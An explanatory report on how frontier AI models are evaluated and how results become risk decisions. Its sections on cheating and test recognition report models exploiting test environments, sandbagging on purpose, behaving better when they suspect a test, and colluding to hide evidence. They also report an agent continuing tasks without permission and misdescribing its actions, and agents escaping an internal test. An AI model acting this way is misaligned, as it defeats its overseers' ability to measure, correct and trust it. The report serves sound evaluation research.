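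The best remedy is held-out data, questions that the testers never publish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, describes tests that rely mostly on private tasks, and METR accepts only model providers that promise not to retain the tasks. Held-out data makes results harder to reproduce. Anyone can check OpenAI's examples because SWE-bench Verified is public, whereas the faults in an equally flawed private test might go unnoticed for years. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent reviewer inspect the rest. A program could also generate new questions for each test, which works well for arithmetic but probably less well for tasks that need judgement.

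The replacement for a faulty benchmark may also be faulty. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

### What a failed test shows

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Poor performance on a test therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers obtained and the best that anyone could obtain from the same model.

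Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of this gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique required extra training, that training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run.

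Those techniques date from around the time of GPT-4, but McFadyen and colleagues' 2026 results with larger token budgets show that the gap has not closed. Small details of the set-up matter too. Desai and colleagues asked their questions without worked examples, and their rankings matched those of an earlier study poorly on four benchmarks that required an exact form of answer (an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks). Only three models appeared in both studies, so the comparison suggests that such details affect results but does not measure how much.

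Testers can narrow the gap by working harder on elicitation. METR first tries out tools and prompts on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate set and checks that it had enough tokens. Using separate tasks prevents the testers from tuning the set-up to the test. But testers have a few weeks, while the users of a released model have years to find better methods. If someone finds a better method, a developer can withdraw the model from its own service but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

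### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability in hours of human work. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t increases, and it can be written as:

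P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 per cent, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If a model's 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours, its 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe a task's difficulty for a person, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

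To place h on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. The number lasting 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 last 16 hours or longer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

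The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because each one takes a skilled person days or weeks of paid work.

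Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks behind METR's time horizons are contrived and that METR timed too few people, drawn from a biased sample. A pseudonymous analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tests part of the second objection. It finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

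Time horizons also depend on the curve used to estimate them. In March 2026 METR estimated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

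Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer, and METR concedes much of it. Its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons for real work are much shorter and that the gap is growing. Those data have a selection problem, because employees choose which tasks to hand over.

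METR's evidence that models are improving rapidly is therefore stronger than its evidence for any particular time horizon in hours. A law that imposed duties on every model with a horizon above, say, 20 hours would depend on the weaker evidence.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program.

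| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheats removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The choice also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

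METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this mostly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and very little on its own best-known measurement. Publishing all three estimates was right, but repairing the faulty tasks and running them again would be a better remedy. Clearer instructions may help, since METR believes a task's wording affects how often models cheat.

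Scoring can distort results even when the model is honest. Many benchmarks use a second language model to judge open-ended answers. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that sharing a format had about twice the effect of measuring the same concept. Part of a judged score may therefore reflect the judge's biases. Testers can reduce this risk by having people grade a sample of the answers and by asking some questions in more than one format.

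### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. If one test and one real example are drawn at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The study shows that models could recognise tests when asked, but not that they would consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour.

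*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research, describes training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned, unprompted, that the situation was probably a test. The experimenters then altered how much of this awareness the reasoning contained. The more awareness it contained, the less often the models acted covertly, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models behaving well because they suspect a test.

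*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. The researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless questions. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. Because the researchers induced this behaviour, the study doesn't show whether models tend to sandbag on their own.

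In one scenario from the work by Apollo and OpenAI, o3 came across a document stating that models with high chemistry scores would not be deployed, and its reasoning shows that it decided to get some questions wrong. The experimenters had planted the document but had not told the model to underperform. None of these studies shows a model hiding a dangerous ability in an actual pre-deployment test. But a successful attempt would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

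METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more concerned if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, a clean result can be a sign of concealment, so a propensity test is very hard to interpret on its own.

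Testers can partly remedy these problems by making test environments more like real use, reading the model's reasoning, and training the model on the tested task to bring out an ability it may be hiding. Reading the reasoning works only while it reflects what the model is doing. Training against that reasoning would teach models to conceal their intentions, so METR welcomes OpenAI's policy of not doing so. Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. METR argues that nobody can tell from traditional pre-deployment testing whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

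The table gives the likely direction of each error, assuming that officials take the result at face value.

| Source of error | Effect on the apparent danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test measures the wrong property | Either | The measured skill may be easier or harder than the harmful one |
| Safety score follows general ability | Usually understates | A more capable model can look safer without any safety work |
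| Faulty questions that reject correct answers | Understates | The model fails tasks it has solved |
| Contamination of a capability test | Overstates | Memory passes for skill |
| Contamination of a safeguard test | Understates | The model has learned to refuse the published prompts |
| Weak elicitation | Understates | Users may later get more from the model than testers did |
| Cheating counted as success | Usually overstates | The model gets credit for work it did not do |
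| Cheating counted as failure | Can understate | The model might have succeeded honestly |
| Too few hard tasks | Either | The upper limit of the model's ability is unknown |
| Tidy, self-contained tasks | Usually overstates | Real work is messier |
| Evaluation awareness | Usually understates | The model behaves better when it suspects a test |
| Sandbagging | Understates | The model hides what it can do |

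## How test results become judgements of risk

Suppose that a capability test avoids all of these errors and shows that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. The minister still does not know how much harm to expect. That depends on how many people would misuse the model, how often they would try, what defences they would face and how much damage a successful attempt would do. A simple product combines these factors:

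expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The number of attempts in a given period is the number of people who try multiplied by how often each one tries. A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Defences outside the model also affect that chance, such as synthetic DNA companies checking their customers' orders.

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. A state weapons programme may succeed more often than a lone amateur and also do more damage when it succeeds, in which case the product of the averages is too low. Calculating the risk separately for each kind of attacker and adding the results is safer.

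A decision about releasing a model depends on the harm that the model adds. Let p₀ be the chance of success without the model, and let u be the uplift, the chance with the model divided by the chance without it. If the number of attempts and the damage stay the same, then:

added harm = attempts × p₀ × (u − 1) × harm per success

When u is 1, the model makes no difference. This version leaves out the possibility that a helpful model tempts more people to try.

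### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease.

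The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Neither group received a protocol or any laboratory training except in safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They estimate that, with so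 few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pools all five tasks puts the uplift on a "typical" task at 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran this pooled analysis only after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

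These results are much less alarming than benchmark scores, which show models beating experts on questions about laboratory protocols. In the trial, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. A government that cited it today as reassurance about current models would be relying on evidence about models several generations old.

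### Which uncertainty matters most

The following example uses invented numbers for everything except uplift. Suppose amateurs make between 1 and 100 attempts a year to release a dangerous virus, with 10 as the best guess. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people, so the expected number of deaths equals the number of attempts. The table shows the expected deaths a year with AI, using the trial's pooled estimate of uplift and the two ends of its interval.

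| Attempts a year | Uplift 0.74 | Uplift 1.42 | Uplift 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 74 | 142 | 262 |

Moving across a row changes the answer by a factor of 3.5, and moving down a column changes it by a factor of 100. If the two uncertainties are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the width of the combined 95 per cent interval is:

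10^√( (log₁₀ 100)² + (log₁₀ 3.54)² ) ≈ 119

The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 119. Measuring uplift perfectly would reduce that factor only to 100, whereas knowing the exact number of attempts would reduce it to 3.5. Officials who want a better estimate of total harm would learn more from the police and intelligence services than from a larger trial.

The uplift trial matters more for the release decision than the estimate of how many attempts occur. With 10 attempts a year, the effect of AI ranges from 2.6 fewer deaths to 16.2 more. A better estimate of the number of attempts would change the size of this effect but could not show whether AI increases or reduces deaths.

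The example also assumes that uplift on one task equals uplift on a whole attack, which is unlikely. If an attack had three independent stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the overall chance by 1.42³, or about 2.9. But stages are rarely independent, because a person who is good at one tends to be good at the others. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three central tasks. A real attacker would also have to equip a laboratory and obtain the materials, both of which the trial supplied. If AI did not help with those stages and almost everyone failed at them, even a large uplift elsewhere would add few successful attacks.

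### Thresholds instead of estimates

AI companies mostly avoid this calculation by using capability thresholds. A company decides in advance that a certain ability would be dangerous enough to require extra precautions, then tests whether each new model has it. This is practical because a company can test its own model but has little information about how many terrorists there are. However, whoever sets the threshold still has to make assumptions about the number of attempts and the harm they would cause. A company that expected 100 attempts a year should set a lower threshold than one that expected a single attempt.

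METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to try one when its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended the idea to sixteen companies, and METR later counted twelve published policies. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

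The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunity for serious sabotage by the AI itself, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
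| Evidence | Tests of capability and behaviour, and an assessment of safeguards, in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests and in-depth reviews, in reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Precaution | Filters, access controls and security measures; stricter measures are recommendations to the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
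| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |

Some of these triggers are much more precise than others. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met by a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. The threshold for known biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the policy does not give a number for "significantly". An uplift of 1.42 might or might not count, so a better trial would not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

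It is also getting harder to show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was sensible, because a company that cannot rule out a danger should not have to wait for proof before taking precautions.

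The company that applies a threshold also earns money from the release, and outsiders can check only some of its work. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk to be low, but underestimating a model's abilities makes its release easier to justify.

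### The promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this commitment conditional. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

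Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest safeguards determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

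The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. In his view, this makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments in future. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but companies faced competition in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic concludes in the policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers.

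Anthropic remains free to pause voluntarily, and in November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Earlier that month, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This is weak evidence because Techkoll's summary is AI-written.

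### Two decisions about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computation, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

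In September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find new security flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI still released the model, so a Critical rating means that a model needs stronger precautions but does not necessarily prevent its release.

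By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. It had a good reason, since agents had just escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into Hugging Face, and rules that focus on public release do little about such accidents. But a threshold is meant to set the response before anyone knows which product it will delay. Revising the rules just as a model reaches the highest level weakens that protection, even if the new rules are stricter.

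Later in September, OpenAI did stop a release because of internal tests, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In testing, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

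Jain said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent agent is also more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask. The release decision therefore depended on propensity, whereas the framework's levels describe capability. A policymaker who looked only at capability thresholds would have predicted neither the sale of GPT-6 Astra, which reached the highest capability level, nor the decision to withhold its successor because of how it behaved.

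The case shows that internal tests can change a commercial decision even when no law requires it. The case is weaker evidence that such tests will do so reliably, because OpenAI has not said which two evaluations the model did worse on or what scores would have been good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument that leads from test results to a decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues draw on that experience to rethink how AI developers should write them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope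 within which they hold.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so under restrictions such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models become more capable.

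Here is a made-up example of an inability argument that follows their structure. The claim is that, for the next six months, no amateur could use a certain model to make a dangerous virus. It depends on six premises:

1. Specialists have listed the ways in which an amateur might use the model to make the virus.
2. They have designed test tasks so that a model that fails the tasks could not help in any of those ways.
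3. The model fails the tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not gain the ability through updates or new tools within the six months.
6. The specialists are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to use the model.

Clymer and colleagues think the last premise may be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. The second premise is also weak, because benchmark scores were poor predictors of the novice trial's results. The fourth fails if the model is sandbagging and the extra training does not overcome it.

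Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the six had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. That leaves a 26 per cent chance that at least one is false. The chance of a catastrophe would be much lower, since most such errors would not lead to one, but a developer could not use this argument alone to show that the risk is below, say, 1 in 1,000.

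Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this type about sabotage by the company's own models. Claim 3 of its eight main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment (a general tendency to pursue harmful goals) is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. Anthropic writes that each line of evidence makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

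Four moderately strong reasons can together make a very strong case, but only if no single problem would undermine them all. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could have misled Anthropic in its assessments of both earlier and current models. The report acknowledges evaluation awareness as a limitation, but this doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review. This is a small step towards a deference argument, but it is worth little without separate grounds for trusting Claude.

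A safety case can be one-sided because the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review it alongside a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines it.

### Safe compared with what?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether testing a model can show that it is safe. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be identical to an ordinary business message, and the model that writes it has no information about what the sender will attach. Whether the output is harmful therefore depends on context that the model lacks. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to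 be outside the model, for example in email filters.

The objection is right about phishing, and about any harm that consists of ordinary work put to a bad use. It is weaker for help with a biological weapon, since very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed instructions, so a refusal prevents more harm than it causes. A model's abilities also matter a great deal once anyone can run it without the developer's filters. Safety cases partly answer the objection too, because Clymer and colleagues apply them to a system in a stated setting, including the staff who review its outputs, and not to a model by itself.

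A model's safety depends partly on what an attacker could use instead. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model creates compared with those alternatives. The novice trial used the internet as the comparison. Companies also compare their models with their rivals', which is more controversial. A company may argue that withholding a model would protect nobody if a competitor already offers an equally dangerous one.

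A series of releases can raise risk substantially even if each one adds little, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that every new model adds 5 per cent to the risk from the models already available, and that companies regard 5 per cent as negligible. After 20 releases, the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times its original level, although every company has met its own standard.

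Both companies' policies allow this argument under certain conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. The duty to state the absolute risk is the more useful condition because it lets outsiders see total risk growing.

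### How much risk is tolerable

None of these methods determines how much risk society should accept. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a safety case should show that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated limit, such as 0.1 per cent. They want lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization rates risks by combining five levels of likelihood with five of severity.

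A limit on risk has to specify which systems and what period it covers. Clymer and colleagues apply theirs to one system during one period of deployment. If companies deployed ten systems a year, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Many people would reject that total risk even if they accepted the risk from each system.

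*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise between explicit limits on risk and companies' current practice. It argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide each release, so companies should define the level of risk they would tolerate, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The paper considers governments the most legitimate bodies to define the tolerable level, because the public bears the risk.

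The invented virus example shows how this would work. Suppose that a government would tolerate one added expected death a year. Rearranging the formula for added harm gives the highest acceptable uplift:

u(max) = 1 + tolerable added harm / (attempts × p₀ × harm per success)

With one attempt a year, a model could double an amateur's chance of success and stay within the limit. With 10 attempts, the highest acceptable uplift is 1.1, and with 100 it is 1.01. The novice trial's interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes all three values, so the trial could not show whether its models met any of these limits.

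## Government testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

A government that sets a limit on risk has to rely on the developer's measurements unless its own staff can test the model. Once a model is on sale, they can test it as any customer could. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, can order a company to hand over an unreleased model, so both test such models with the company's consent.

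### How an institute gets access

The institutes get access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute planned to work with UK AISI on safety feedback to the two companies. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said at the time that UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. UK AISI has since announced closer partnerships with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and Microsoft (May 2026).

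In return, companies get help from government specialists whom they cannot easily hire. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, helped with the American hacking tests of o1. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

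The developer also decides whether testers can switch off the model's filters. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on the model's June 2024 release, contrasts outside testers' access to that model with the practice of DeepMind, which had let testers turn its safety filters down or off. The American institute, then called CAISI, said that by May 2026 developers were frequently giving it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

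Testers have the model for a limited period before release. In the 2024 tests, staff first tried their evaluations on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for signs that faults in the set-up were holding the model back, and fixed those they found before running the full set. Some faults remained with o1, so staff made more repairs and ran everything again. These checks and repairs took time that staff could have spent drawing out the model's best performance, and UK AISI concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

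The institutes give their findings to the developer before the release date, which leaves some time to act on them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the system. This is the developer's own account, but finding vulnerabilities before criminals do is a plausible benefit.

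The developer alone decides whether to release the model, but in practice the government controls how much the public learns about the tests. The institutes published their 2024 results 28 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings either time.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered the first three. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. In some tests the model answered questions, and in others it worked as an agent with software tools. Experts also watched the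 models work to understand their strengths and weaknesses.

The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
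| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The institutes counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This measure fits the case of an attacker who can tell when an attempt has failed and try again. It gives higher scores than the average success rate over all attempts, which was 34.5 per cent for o1 on the American challenges.

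On those challenges, o1 solved 18 of the 40, while the two best comparison models solved 14 each. The gap of 10 percentage points is only slightly larger than the standard errors, which are about 8 points. But all the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model did, plus four that each runner-up did not. If two models were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same one about one time in eight. o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

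The British scores depend on even fewer tasks. UK AISI rated its 47 challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them, with apprentice level meaning one to three years of professional experience. In November the upgraded Sonnet solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36 per cent). In December, when it served as a comparison for o1, it solved six of 13 (46 per cent). The model appeared to improve by 10 percentage points because it solved one more task in a set that had one task fewer. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also give two figures for o1 at this level, 46 per cent in the opening list of findings and 36 per cent in the results.

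UK AISI also examined how much human help Sonnet needed on tasks it had failed alone. A tester might describe the weakness in the target system and see whether the model could exploit it, or correct the model's commands whenever it got stuck. A real attacker can work alongside a model, so a task the model cannot finish alone may still be within the attacker's reach.

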